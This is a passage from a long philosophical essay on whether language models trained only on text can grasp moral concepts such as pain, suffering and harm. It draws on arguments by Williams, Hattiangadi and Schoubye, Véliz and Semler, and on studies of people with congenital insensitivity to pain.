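Swapping "pain" with "pleasure" and "avoid" with "seek" throughout turns sentence 2 into sentence 3 and vice versa. Sentence 1 becomes "Pleasure is the opposite of pain", which expresses the same relation. The learner could therefore take "pain" to mean pleasure and "avoid" to mean seek, and the reverse, and every sentence would still be true.

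Two moral sentences don't help:

4. Cruelty causes pain.
5. Kindness causes pleasure.

If we also swap "cruelty" with "kindness", the list is again unchanged. The learner can therefore tell that there are two opposed groups of words, but not which group is bad.

Now add three more:

6. Burns cause pain.
7. Cake causes pleasure.
8. Burns leave scars.

Swapping "burns" with "cake" works for sentences 6 and 7, but it turns sentence 8 into "Cake leaves scars", which isn't on the list, so the symmetry breaks. English has many such asymmetries. For example, it has the word "painkiller" but no corresponding word "pleasurekiller". A model trained on a library's worth of text is therefore very unlikely to confuse the places of "pain" and "pleasure" in the language.

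Sentence 8 distinguishes "pain" from "pleasure" by its relations to other words, but the learner needs something more to connect the word to pain itself. If it already knows from pictures what burns and scars are, it can identify pain as something that burns cause and people avoid. Otherwise "burns" and "scars" are two more unknown words, and Newman's objection applies to the longer list. The learner could instead assume that the sentences are mostly true and look for the interpretation that best fits the world, as Guerzhoy's octopus does with his theories of the islands, but it would need some idea of what the world might contain. Even if it finds the right fit, it has identified pain only by its causes and by how people respond to it.

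### When a correspondence is a representation

*Agentic Large Language Models* reports the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick's view that researchers should settle such questions by studying what goes on inside models, and not by thought experiments alone. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Iwan Williams sets out what they should look for. Matching structure isn't enough for representation, because distances among the states of a frog's brain might happen to match distances among asteroids in a remote galaxy, and the frog doesn't represent the asteroids. Williams also requires that the system's processing respond to the internal structure, and that its success at its task depend on how well that structure matches what it represents. Rats seem to meet both requirements. Certain cells in a rat's brain become active in particular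 places, cells for neighbouring places are strongly connected, and the rat may use this map to find short routes.

A language model might succeed without any such map of the world. Its internal structure may match the colours only because it matches the way people write about colours. Williams separates the two possibilities with a hypothetical case in which Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. If a model still outputs "Warsaw", its answer is wrong about Poland but correctly predicts what people write.

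A similar case can arise with moral words. Suppose vets discover that a common way of trimming puppies' claws causes severe pain, but the news hasn't spread. A model that calls the practice harmless would still predict the text correctly, but it would be wrong about the puppies. Williams suggests testing whether the model's internal structure helps it to be right about the world or to predict text. Researchers would adjust the structure to better fit the world, then to better fit the statistics of text, and compare the effects on performance.

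None of the studies Williams reviews makes that comparison. When one group altered models' internal states to match the true locations of cities less closely, the models became worse at naming a city's country. This suggests that the structure matters, but the group did not test whether a structure based on word statistics would matter as much. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models encode moral concepts in a way "isomorphic to human judgment". One would expect such a match whether the models track harm or only what people say about harm. Williams expects more real-world representation in models also trained on human ratings, since raters prefer true and helpful answers.

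### Whether a model's words mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue for a more radical conclusion:

1. For a piece of language to have a literal meaning, whoever produces it must have certain intentions and beliefs.
2. Language models have no such intentions or beliefs.
3. So the outputs of language models have no meaning.

The case for premise 1 begins with ambiguity. A teenager who calls Finn's trick wicked may be condemning it or admiring it, and his intention settles which. In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own example, Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says that a bat is stuck there. They expect most people to judge that she said something false, although her sentence is true if "bat" means a cricket bat. They extend the point to all words, because the same sounds or marks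 could belong to infinitely many possible languages, and a speaker has to pick out the conventions of one of them. The speaker's intentions can be implicit, so even a child who has never thought about conventions can have them.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye base premise 2 on how models work. Training rewards a model for predicting tokens, so if it has any implicit intention, it is to predict a token. The same kind of network can learn from proteins or brain scans, and nothing in its vectors indicates that they stand for words. They also claim that "bat" gets the same vector whatever it means in the sentence, but this is true only of the vector the model starts from. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, describes how later internal states depend on the context, so that a model can distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas.

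On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own account, Sita has an implicit intention when her thought about a bat explains why she says "bat". A model may well have one internal state for "wicked" as condemnation and another for "wicked" as praise, and the difference may explain what it writes next. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would deny that either state is a thought about wickedness, because they think these states carry information only about tokens. Premise 2 therefore depends on the same disputed question of what internal structure can represent.

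They object to the inferential role theory using the example of "and", which should be its easiest case. The truth table for "and" gives 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. An electrical circuit can follow the same table, with 1 for high voltage and 0 for low, without expressing the thought that two things are both true. If we swap 0 and 1 throughout the table, as in the pain example, we get the table for "or", so the same circuit computes "and" or "or" depending on which voltage we count as true.

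They also imagine a language, English*, whose sentences look exactly like English sentences but mean very different things. A model trained on English* would end up with the same parameters and write the same things. But it is hard to imagine who would speak English*. If only "pain" and "pleasure" changed places, truthful speakers who wrote "Burns cause pain" would have to enjoy being burned. If all the words changed meaning, the speakers would have to be writing about something else that follows the same patterns as human life. Such a community is very unlikely, but if it is possible at all, a model's internal structure does not by itself determine what its words are about, though the words' history might.

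Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people learn true things from chatbots. They compare the chatbots' outputs to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to look like an English sentence. Readers treat the trail as if a competent speaker had written it, which gives it what Hattiangadi and Schoubye call "ersatz" meaning.

### Borrowed reference

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, think the sceptics overlook the history of words. A model's training data contain words that people have used to refer to things. In a case that Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt from them, Lucy reads on an unreliable web page that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She had never heard of Peano before, and her only belief about him is false, because Gödel proved it. Yet when she repeats the claim to her teacher, she says something false about Peano. She got the name from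 people who use it for him, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model can get its words the same way. Two models with identical parameters, one trained on English and the other on English*, would then refer to different things.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a word requires intending to use it as the person it came from does. They quote the philosopher Saul Kripke, who said that if he heard the name "Napoleon" and gave it to his pet aardvark, he would not be using it for the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that such an intention must be very slight, little more than an intention to be part of a linguistic community, and that they know of no clear argument that models can't have it. Kripke's example isn't such an argument, because the pet owner starts a new use of the name, while a model that calls the usual things cruel continues the old use. Hattiangadi and Schoubye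 can still insist that continuing a use is different from intending to continue it.

The reference of "cruel" may be harder to borrow than that of "Peano". The name goes back to one man, but "cruel" doesn't go back to one sample of cruelty, and people still argue about whether bullfighting is cruel. Rhee notes that another defence of inherited reference covers proper names and what its author calls paradigm terms, which leaves open whether moral words qualify. *Good on Twin Earth* (2014) argues that moral terms are not natural kind terms, such as "water", but that they refer in a similar way and are similarly hard to define. A model can borrow the reference of "cruel" if English speakers all use the word for one property despite their disagreements, but if different groups use it for different properties, it is unclear which one the model has borrowed.

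Borrowed reference also requires very little understanding, as Lucy shows. Like the learner with only five sentences, a model could refer to pain without being able to tell it from pleasure. Rhee accepts that reference can be inherited but thinks this doesn't explain how a model uses the word well. Inferential roles can explain this. The community would determine what "cruel" is about, and the relations the model has learned would make up its grasp of the concept, to whatever degree it has one. This combination is a better defence of learning from text than either theory alone, because Newman's objection is about reference, which the relations no longer have to determine.

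### Whether models "grasp morality in concept"

Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, rely on relations for much more. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A concept consists of everything it signifies and everything that signifies it.
2. Values such as fairness are social objects, which a society's members shape as they use them.
3. The body of all text is a very good model of a society's whole system of meanings.
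4. A large language model approximates that body of text.
5. So a large language model grasps morality "in concept", even before developers adjust its behaviour.

Pock and colleagues think such a model contains many conflicting moral outlooks, and they don't claim that its values are good. In their view, training it to behave well removes some of these outlooks and leaves those of the trainers.

Premise 1 creates a problem for the conclusion. In their theory, experiences signify one another, as when a loud noise signifies a threat to an animal. For the child who gets the small slice of cake, the sight of the two slices is part of what "unfair" signifies. For the model, they say, both signs and objects are tokens. By their own definition, the child and the model have different concepts, so the conclusion requires a reason to think that the model's lack of such experiences doesn't matter.

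Their reason is that the truth about some social objects is "determinate in language". They argue that people have done horrible things in the name of good values, so our written ideals are a better guide than our conduct. That is a good reason to consult the ideals, but it doesn't show that text determines how they apply. No text can make it true that Marek was frightened in the lagoon, even though a written rule can make it true that someone has jumped a queue. The argument is therefore more convincing for fairness, where rules and agreements matter a great deal, than for suffering or cruelty.

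Pock and colleagues themselves see problems with premise 3. Cultures with strong oral traditions contribute little text to the training data, and the data may be unrepresentative in other ways. Victims of cruelty also often leave no written account of it.

It is also hard to say what would count against their conclusion. They imagine a model that judges it acceptable to help a friend spread fake news, and suggest that we might read this verdict as evidence of a moral outlook that exists in society instead of correcting it at once. But almost any verdict has a defender somewhere. If a model calls Finn's false ship's light kind, someone has probably written that hope is a gift even when it is false. A better test is whether the model's other answers fit the verdict. A model that also predicts Marek will be grateful when he finds out may have an unusual view of kindness, but one that predicts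 he will be furious and judges that Finn owes him an apology probably has a poor grasp of the word.

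## Suffering and harm: whether one must have felt pain to have the concept

A language model trained on a large amount of text is very unlikely to confuse "pain" with "pleasure", but it has presumably never been in pain. Many people suspect that such a learner doesn't really know what pain is, and so can't know what is wrong with causing it. Having felt pain is a much less obvious requirement for understanding harm, because a person can be seriously harmed without feeling anything. People often obscure this difference by using "pain", "suffering" and "harm" interchangeably.

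### Pain, suffering, harm and welfare

In the ordinary sense, a pain is a sensation, usually felt in some part of the body, such as the ache of a bad tooth. Dretske, in *The Epistemology of Pain*, sides with those who think that nobody can be in pain without feeling it. In his view, if a film absorbs you so much that you stop noticing your headache, your head doesn't hurt until you notice it again.

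Most pains are unpleasant, but *Pain for Ethicists*, from the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, mentions numerous published cases of patients who report pain without finding it unpleasant. A milder, everyday example is a runner whose legs ache the morning after a marathon. She is in pain, but she may be pleased with the ache, and it would be odd to say that she is suffering. People can also suffer terribly without physical pain, as a widow may in her grief.

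Welfare is how well a person's life goes for her. Hedonists think that only feelings count towards it. Others think that it depends on getting what one wants, or on having things like friendship and knowledge whether or not one enjoys them. On a common account, an event harms someone if it leaves her with less welfare than she would otherwise have had. If W is the welfare in a whole life, the harm done by an event e is

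harm(e) = W(life without e) − W(life with e).

On some theories of welfare, a person can be harmed without feeling anything. Suppose a woman's closest friend repeats her secrets at dinner parties to get a laugh. She never finds out, and nobody treats her any differently. If hedonists are right, the friend may have wronged her but hasn't harmed her. If welfare includes having real friends, the friend has harmed her, because she has lost something important without knowing it.

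A loss can also be a harm because of what would have come later. A man of twenty who dies in his sleep from a gas leak feels nothing, and he is never around to miss the sixty years he would otherwise have had. Most people think he has lost a great deal. The formula supports this view because it compares two whole lives and doesn't require a moment at which the loss hurts. The Greek philosopher Epicurus concluded instead that death is nothing to us, because the dead feel nothing and aren't around to miss anything.

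No sensation corresponds to such a comparison, so a learner that has felt nothing is at little disadvantage in making it. The learner may still have trouble with welfare. To know how much the man lost, it has to know what would have made those sixty years worth living, and if hedonists are right, that is entirely a matter of feelings.

Survivors can also lose something important to them without suffering. Bioethics Today's *Suffering Is Not Useless* considers a professor whose brain injury damages his ability to think, which mattered to him. He may automatically count as suffering if suffering depends on losing what one values, but he may not if it depends on failing to flourish, since he could find fulfilment in his faith or his relationships.

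### Whether suffering must be felt

Two philosophers at the University of Glasgow disagree about whether all suffering is experience. In *Why We Should Be Experientialists about Suffering* (2025), Michael Brady argues that it is. In his account, a person suffers when she has an unpleasant experience and an active desire that it stop. A runner in discomfort is not suffering if she has no such desire, or if it is too faint to affect what she thinks and does.

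Jennifer Corns thinks that suffering is a significant disruption to agency, which is a person's capacity to act as the various things they are, such as a living body, a parent or a distance runner. In *Pain and Suffering* (2024), she accepts that the clearest cases of suffering feel bad, but denies that all suffering does. Brady illustrates how his account differs from hers with the example of an academic manager whose colleagues undermine him behind his back. On Corns's account, the manager may be suffering before he suspects anything, while on Brady's he isn't suffering yet, although he may already have been harmed.

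Ordinary speech doesn't settle the matter. Corns points out that we talk about suffering a financial loss as readily as suffering a headache. Brady replies that we also say a shoreline suffers erosion and a chair suffers under his weight, though neither has agency that could be disrupted.

Brady regards another argument as decisive:

1. If suffering is objective, it consists in undermining some good, such as agency or flourishing.
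2. Whatever promotes that good therefore can't be suffering.
3. The pain that makes you protect an injured ankle promotes any such good, and so does the remorse that makes you apologise.
4. That pain and that remorse are genuine suffering.
5. So suffering isn't objective.

The bioethicist Tyler Tate would deny step 4 because he thinks pain that a child needs to grow up well isn't suffering. Brady replies that grief is part of a good life and is plainly suffering. Step 2 looks weaker than step 4. Remorse may stop a man from working or sleeping while helping him mend a friendship, and Corns counts a significant disruption to any one of these roles as suffering. Brady thinks this reply switches from one kind of agency to another, but Corns's account seems to allow a state to disrupt one kind and help the other.

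Brady's *Suffering as Experiential* (2022), an earlier reply to Corns, offers a better objection. People who have just fallen in love can't sleep, eat or think clearly, and they neglect their friends and their work. Their agency is badly disrupted, yet they feel wonderful. The debate is still open, and *Suffering as Narrative Imprisonment* (2026) adds an account connecting suffering to how people understand their own lives.

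Corns's view makes it easier to see how a learner that has felt nothing could grasp suffering. The learner would mainly have to know what people are trying to do and what gets in their way, and novels and medical records contain plenty of both. Brady's view seems to make this harder, because it treats an unpleasant experience as part of what suffering is. But it implies that the learner lacks the concept only if we add a premise about how understanding depends on experience, since a view about what suffering is doesn't settle what it takes to think about it. Someone who has never had a dream, for example, can know that dreams are experiences and understand that a nightmare frightened her husband.

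### Véliz's argument

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, defends such a premise. Her subject is moral agency, and she asks whether algorithms can be responsible for what they do. She compares them to "moral zombies", imaginary creatures that act just as we do but feel nothing. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To understand what it means to inflict pain on someone, one must know from experience what pain is like.
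2. Only a being that has felt pain knows this.
3. Moral zombies and algorithms have never felt anything.
4. So they don't understand what it means to inflict pain.
5. Only beings with this understanding can be moral agents.
6. So moral zombies and algorithms are not moral agents.

Steps 1 to 4 concern the grasp of a concept, and one could accept them while rejecting step 5.

Véliz supports step 1 with an account of how people decide what to do. In her view, sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, is the basis of an "internal moral lab". Before acting, we imagine what might happen to others and how it would feel. A man about to slam a car door notices his daughter's fingers on the frame. He remembers what a crushed finger is like, his stomach tightens, and he stops. A zombie might also stop. But if a woman asks a zombie to get off her foot because it hurts, Véliz doubts that a zombie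 that has never felt pain would be responding to the woman's reason.

In this account, the lab gives the man some knowledge of what would happen to his daughter and a motive to prevent it. The motive is important to Véliz's case because she follows the philosopher David Hume in holding that beliefs alone don't move anyone to act morally. It matters less to whether someone has the concept of pain, since a torturer may know exactly how a crushed finger feels and slam the door for that reason.

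Véliz thinks people need only a general sense of what pleasure and pain are like, not experience of every kind of pain. Similar experience makes it easier for one person to understand another, but someone who has never given birth can still empathise with a woman in labour and want to relieve her pain.

She also argues that a system without feeling has to rely on proxies. A programmer could instruct it not to make people frown or cry, which would prevent a good deal of suffering. But a nurse is right to vaccinate a small child even if it makes him cry. The programmer could add an exception for vaccinations, but the next unfamiliar case would need another, and the system would still be trying to avoid tears rather than harm.

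The vaccination case is weaker than it looks. The child's tears are a good sign of pain, because the needle hurts. A system that detected pain without error would make the same mistake if its only rule was to avoid causing pain. The system lacks the knowledge that a moment's pain is worth accepting to prevent measles, and people don't learn about measles by feeling pain.

Anyone judging another's pain has to rely on outward signs, which can mislead. *Beyond pain privacy and pain meters* notes that people can be in pain without showing it, and that a good actor can show it without being in pain. The nurse can't feel the pain in the child's arm, so she relies on these signs too. Véliz's argument is more convincing if it concerns how a person interprets such signs. The nurse can take the tears as a sign of something she knows from her own experience, while a system without feeling can only connect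 them to more signs and descriptions.

### Semler's third-person concept

In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) replies that a being with no experience at all could, in principle, have the concept of pain. But in her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), which Véliz helped to supervise, she argues that existing AI systems have only a minimal level of the competence that moral agency requires.

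For Semler, having a concept means roughly being able to use it appropriately and accurately. She adds that this may take some demanding skills, such as recombining concepts freely. Someone who can think that the nurse is tired and the patient is in pain should also be able to think that the patient is tired and the nurse is in pain. Her argument about pain has four main steps:

1. When we think about other people's pain, we use a third-person concept of it.
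2. A being that has never felt pain can have everything in the concept of pain except the knowledge of how pain feels from the inside.
3. Nobody possesses any concept completely, so lacking one part doesn't amount to lacking the concept.
4. The missing part isn't needed in order to know one's obligations and fulfil them.

The third-person concept of pain includes what causes it, how people in pain behave, that they want it to stop, and that causing it is bad. A learner could get all of this from text.

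Step 1 is only partly true. A father who winces when he sees his daughter's fingers in the car door seems to be thinking of her pain by way of his own. But an anaesthetist can work out a dose from a patient's weight and the planned operation without imagining the scalpel. People evidently think about other people's pain in both ways, which is enough for Semler, who only has to show that the second way is possible.

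In support of step 3, Semler points out that a person can have the concept of sandpaper without ever having touched any. She knows that it is rough and what people use it for, and feeling it would add little. But some parts of a concept matter more than others. Someone might know how every chess piece moves and the names of all the champions, but not that the players are trying to checkmate each other's king. She lacks only one fact, yet it is doubtful that she knows what chess is. Véliz and Semler could agree on what the learner is missing and still disagree about how essential it is to the concept.

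For step 4, Semler cites the philosopher Lidal Dror, who argues that someone outside an oppressed group needs to know that its members were hurt, and perhaps how much, but not exactly what the hurt feels like. An outsider can often find out how much something hurts without sharing the experience. For example, if patients would rather lose a month's pay than have a certain procedure again, the procedure is probably very painful.

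### Mary before and after the burn

The philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a scientist called Mary, who has lived all her life in a black-and-white room. She knows every physical fact about colour vision, but has never seen anything red. When she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what it is like to see red.

Semler notes that people who argue about Mary take it for granted that she had the concept of red before she left. This is hard to deny, since Mary knew that tomatoes are red and couldn't have wondered what red looks like without some concept of it. She lacked a phenomenal concept, which is a concept of an experience that a person acquires by having that experience. After seeing the tomato, she can think of red as the colour that looks like *this*.

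Mørch's *Phenomenal Knowledge Why* applies the Mary thought experiment to pain. Her Mary knows all the physiology of pain but has never felt any, perhaps because her room was very safe or because she was born with an insensitivity to pain that she later cures. Before she burns her hand and feels pain for the first time, she could explain why hospitals stock morphine and would say that torture is wrong. If the original Mary had the concept of red before seeing it, this Mary had the concept of pain before the burn. So the strongest reading of the requirement, on which a learner without the experience has no concept of pain at all, is very probably false.

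Philosophers still disagree about what Mary gains from the burn. Jackson originally answered that she learns a new fact. David Lewis held that she only acquires abilities, such as imagining, remembering and recognising pain. Others think she gets a new way of thinking about facts she already knew. If Lewis is right, Mary already knew every fact about pain from her books, but she couldn't use Véliz's moral lab and might have been slow to notice that a colleague was in pain. If Jackson's original answer was right, there was a fact about pain that she didn't know, but one would still have to show that this fact matters morally.

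### How much pain is enough

Véliz's concession about childbirth makes her view more plausible but harder to state precisely. Suppose one twin's only pain was a toe she stubbed when she was six, and her sister has never felt any pain. They have read the same books about torture and answer every question about it the same way. By Véliz's standard, the first twin may well understand what torturers do to people but the second does not, and it is hard to believe that a stubbed toe could make so large a difference.

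Véliz could reply that the first twin can think of torture as like the pain in her toe, only far worse and much longer, whereas her sister has no pain to extrapolate from. In Julian Michael's version of the octopus story, O needed only a short demonstration of light and dark to understand colour words he had learned underwater, and one small pain might likewise be enough to understand "agony". But nearly everything the first twin knows about torture would still come from reading, so the less experience Véliz requires, the more she must accept that people can learn about suffering from words.

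Semler argues against the extrapolation. Being sad now and then doesn't mean that Mel understands depression, and a depressed friend could fairly object if she claimed to. Conversely, a man who has never been a refugee can understand why it matters morally that someone is one. We also know that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, though we have no idea what its suffering is like.

These cases show that some experience may not be enough to have the concept, and that the same experience isn't necessary. They don't show that a being could have the concept without any experience, because Mel and everyone else in them can feel. We may well think the octopus is in a state that is bad for it in the way pain is bad for us. Semler acknowledges this gap and calls her claim partly speculative, since nobody has yet met a being that understands morality and feels nothing. She thinks her opponents must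 explain why a little experience should make the difference.

Step 2 of Véliz's argument also has a problem. Suppose a surgeon gives the second twin a vivid false memory of stubbing her toe. She would then know what it is like as well as her sister does, although it never happened. The requirement should therefore be the ability to imagine how pain feels, which people usually gain by feeling it. Véliz could accept this change without weakening her argument much, since a machine that feels nothing presumably can't imagine pain either. She also suggests that moral emotions may require a minimum sensitivity to pleasure and pain, but doesn't say how much.

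### Pain words and crying

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) suggests that people learn the word "pain" as a new way of expressing pain, not as a label for a sensation they have found by looking inward. When a child falls over and cries, adults comfort him and teach him exclamations such as "Ow!", and later sentences such as "My knee hurts." Wittgenstein proposes that the sentence replaces the crying and doesn't describe it. Both sides discussed so far instead treat "pain" as a word for something that a person either knows from the inside or works out from the outside.

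If this is right, a learner that has felt nothing has no cry for the words to replace. When a chatbot produces "That hurts", the words may imitate human speech well, but they don't replace anything. In Harnad's terms, "pain" would be one of the basic words that nobody can learn from a dictionary, although we don't learn it the way we learn "horse", by recognising things.

Wittgenstein argues against the view that each of us knows what "pain" means from our own case. In section 293 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, he asks how anyone could generalise from one case "so irresponsibly". He imagines that everyone has a box containing something they call a beetle, and that nobody can look into anyone else's box. The boxes might all contain different things. If the word "beetle" still had a use in these people's language, it would not be to name what was in the box. The example counts against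 the idea that a private sensation gives "pain" its meaning, and so against one way of defending Véliz's first step.

But the shared use of "pain" includes crying out, running to a child who has fallen, and putting a plaster on his knee, as well as drawing inferences. A learner trained only on text has read about these activities without taking part in them. That lack of participation would be its disadvantage, and giving it the missing sensation might not be enough to make up for it.

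Wittgenstein also asks, in section 315, whether someone who had never felt pain could understand the word "pain". He leaves the question open and asks how we could find out. If we decide by checking whether the person uses the word as others do, we have already adopted something close to Semler's standard.

### Whether the badness of pain is what goes missing

Semler's learner knows that causing pain is bad. Véliz's best response is that it doesn't know *why*, and that knowing why is essential to the concept of pain. Suppose a torturer drills into someone's tooth. Mitchell points out in *Can Evaluativism about Unpleasant Pains meet the Normative Condition?* that this is bad for the victim in several ways. The drill damages the tooth, and the victim is probably frightened about what comes next. But the pain is also unpleasant, and it seems bad for that reason alone. A learner that has felt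 nothing can understand tooth decay, but it is less clear what it understands by "unpleasant" beyond the fact that people try to avoid whatever the word applies to.

The philosopher Guy Kahane argues in *Feeling pain for the very first time* (2009) that someone who feels pain for the first time gains new normative knowledge, which is knowledge of what is good or bad or what there is reason to do. As Mørch reports his view, such a person learns why pain is bad and why we shouldn't inflict it on others. On this view, Mary may have firmly believed that burns are bad because she had read it, but she learns what is bad about them when she burns her hand on the stove.

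Mørch defends a related claim about behaviour. She imagines Maya, who has never felt pain and doesn't know that people avoid it. When Maya steps on a sharp nail, she can predict at once that she and everyone else will try to avoid this feeling unless they have some reason not to. She seems to need only one experience to make this prediction, whereas scientists need many observations to establish a regularity. If Mørch is right, the feeling of pain explains why people try to avoid it in a way that no amount of physiology does.

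One can resist Kahane's conclusion by giving a different account of why pain is bad. Many philosophers think pain is bad because the person who has it dislikes it. The patients who report pain without minding it seem to support this view, since their pain doesn't seem bad. On this account, the third-person concept leaves out very little of moral importance, because the sensation itself isn't what makes pain bad. Semler's learner doesn't know what the sensation is like, but it knows that people dislike pain, how strongly they dislike it and what they will do to make it stop.

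Brady's account of suffering is surprisingly close to this. He holds that suffering must be an experience, but he also thinks that a sensation is unpleasant partly because the person wants it to stop. A learner that understood wanting would therefore understand a large part of unpleasantness. Yet Brady also writes that we would hardly know how to answer a person who failed to see that pain is bad because it hurts. Semler's learner could agree with that claim, but Kahane's point would be that it doesn't understand the claim.

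In *Pain, dislike and experience*, Kahane (2009) rejects the view that pain is bad just because people dislike it. He argues that even if pain is bad only when someone dislikes it, its badness can still be due to how it feels. Similarly, a match lights only where there is oxygen, but it doesn't follow that the oxygen is what burns. If Kahane is right, a learner that knows all about dislike knows when pain is bad without knowing what makes it bad.

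Another reply grants that feeling matters but denies that one must have felt pain to judge how bad it is. *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection* discusses a similar argument by the philosopher L. A. Paul, who holds that you can know what an experience is like only by having it, and that you can't judge the value of what it is like, even approximately, without knowing what it is like. The objection is that the argument relies on two meanings of "knowing what it is like", which could mean being able to call the exact feeling to mind or just knowing roughly how good or bad it is. People who have never had a kidney stone can't call the feeling to mind, but most of them know that it is much worse than a stubbed toe. The reply works well for people who have felt other pains. Semler's learner could rank these pains just as accurately from patients' reports, but Kahane would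 say that it still didn't know what it was ranking.

How much a learner misses by never having suffered may also depend on the kind of suffering. Brent Kious argues that suffering adds little to the importance of the other interests that come with it. A widow's grief matters largely because she has lost her husband, and a learner can understand that loss without having grieved. But a toothache need not threaten anything else the patient cares about, so if it is bad, that is mostly because it hurts. Kahane's argument is therefore stronger for simple bodily pain than for the losses that make up much of what we call harm.

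Suppose an anaesthetic fails during an operation. The patient is awake and in agony, but a muscle relaxant keeps her still, and another drug later erases her memory of it. Nobody finds out, and she goes home happy. The usual effects of pain are all absent, so a learner that understood pain only through its effects would conclude that nothing bad had happened. Semler's learner could reach the right verdict, because many writers hold that pain is bad while it lasts, whatever its effects. But it would have to take their word for that.

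## People who lack the experience: insensitivity to pain and blindness from birth

Semler's learner knows about pain only from what others say about it, and some real people are in nearly the same position. People with congenital insensitivity to pain have never felt an injury hurt. MedlinePlus' *Congenital insensitivity to pain* explains that they can tell sharp from dull and hot from cold, but cannot sense that a drink is burning their tongue. Children with the condition may wound their own fingers by biting them, and a broken bone can go unnoticed. They still grow up among people who talk about pain, so researchers can check how well they understand it.

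People born blind similarly lack the experience of colour. Colour has very little moral importance, but studies of blindness show more precisely than studies of pain insensitivity which facts a person can learn without the experience and which she tends to miss.

### Drilled teeth and treadmill falls

Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006) studied how people with insensitivity to pain perceive the pain of others in *Is pain the price of empathy?*. The study included twelve patients and a large control group of people who feel pain normally, according to Neurocritic's blog post *Misery and Empathy* (2006). The patients didn't grimace or pull away when researchers pricked them, pinched them or put something heated to 50°C against their skin.

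In one test, the patients and controls rated from 1 to 10 how much situations described in words would hurt other people. The situations included a mosquito bite and having a tooth drilled without a painkiller. The patients' ratings did not differ from the controls'. In another test, the patients did about as well as the controls at judging from people's faces whether those people were in pain.

The third test used clips from a website of funny accidents. In the clips, a boxer badly strained his ankle, a gymnast fell from a bar and a woman fell forward on a treadmill, but viewers couldn't see the victims' expressions or hear them cry out. The patients gave lower ratings than the controls, disagreed more with one another, and found the clips less upsetting.

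The first two results count strongly against the view that a person must have felt pain to have the concept of it. Someone who rates the pain of a drilled tooth and a mosquito bite much as everyone else does, and who can see pain in a stranger's face, has the third-person concept that Semler describes. The patients may still differ slightly from other people, since a small difference is easy to miss with only twelve patients. The questionnaire also asks about things whose painfulness is common knowledge, and many people who have never had a tooth drilled know that others dread it.

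A fall on a treadmill has no such reputation, so the viewer has to judge from the woman's movements how hard her knees hit the belt. Someone who has skinned his own knees may feel a twinge that helps him judge. Danziger and his colleagues favour the explanation that without past pain, an observer may greatly underestimate what others feel when there are no emotional cues. But the patients' own painless accidents may also have misled them. A man who once walked for a week on a broken ankle may find it hard to believe that a strained one is agony. If that is why the ratings were low, a learner with no body wouldn't have this particular problem. The study can't separate the two explanations.

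Some patients judged the clips much better than others. Those who scored higher on a questionnaire about emotional empathy tended to attribute more pain to other people, whether they were judging faces or accidents. The controls showed no such link, although the two groups had similar empathy scores overall. Danziger and his colleagues conclude that a person with enough empathy can fully acknowledge pain of a kind he has never felt. A correlation among twelve people can depend on two or three of them, so this needs a larger study, which is hard to do with such a rare condition. People who care about others plausibly learn more about what hurts them. The reverse case also seems to exist in psychopathy, where people feel pain themselves but have little concern for others.

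### What the brain scans add

According to a popular theory, we understand other people's pain by simulating it. Seeing someone shut her hand in a drawer activates some of the brain regions that are active when we hurt ourselves, and proponents of the theory consider this activity a faint copy of pain. If they are right, people who have never felt pain should be unable to simulate it.

Danziger, Isabelle Faillenot and Roland Peyron tested this in 2009. They scanned the brains of thirteen patients and thirteen controls who were looking at photographs of injuries and at faces in pain (Jarrett, *The empathic powers of those who can’t feel pain*, 2009; Inserm, *Peut-on partager une douleur que l’on n’a jamais éprouvée ?*, 2009). Two regions that researchers associate with pain, the insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex, became active in both groups. The team concluded that activity there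 need not be an automatic copy of the observer's own pain, and may instead reflect how upsetting the sight is.

However, greater activity in these regions was accompanied by greater bodily arousal only in the controls. Among the patients only, those with higher empathy scores had stronger activity in regions near the brain's midline that people use to take another person's perspective. The patients may therefore have been working out what the injured person felt, while the controls partly felt it themselves.

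Jarrett suggests that the patients drew on psychological pain, such as grief or the hurt of being left out, which involves the same two regions. *tension type headache as unique pain* (2009), a case report, fits this suggestion. Its patient, who apparently had the condition, had felt only one pain, a headache that the report connects with the loss of a loved one. The report cites evidence that the brain regulates physical pain and the distress of separation through the same mechanisms.

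The scans can't confirm that the patients were feeling something like grief, though. Rütgen and colleagues (2015), in *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation*, point out that both regions also respond to anything that stands out and to tasks that require mental control. NOI Group's *hard to ignore* quotes a finding that normally painful pressure activated the supposed pain regions in two people with congenital insensitivity to pain, just as it does in anyone else. Activity in these regions therefore doesn't show that somebody is in pain or imagining it.

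*Pain suffering and the self* reports that when people born without a limb see an injury to that part of someone else's body, activity increases only in brain regions associated with emotional empathy, such as the anterior insula. It argues that thinking about another person's experience can be enough to cause distress, even in an observer whose body has never sent the corresponding signals.

Véliz could accept nearly all of this. She requires a general sense of what pleasure and pain are like, and a patient who has mourned a brother knows what it is to feel terrible. He could then use her "internal moral lab" by imagining an injury as bad in something like the way his grief was. These patients' cases refute the claim that one must have felt *bodily* pain to understand other people's bodily pain, but they can't refute the claim that one must have felt bad in some way.

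### Dulling pain in people who have felt it

People born insensitive to pain have had their whole lives to find other ways of understanding it. Some researchers have instead studied people who normally feel pain, reducing it for an hour or two and measuring how they respond to others.

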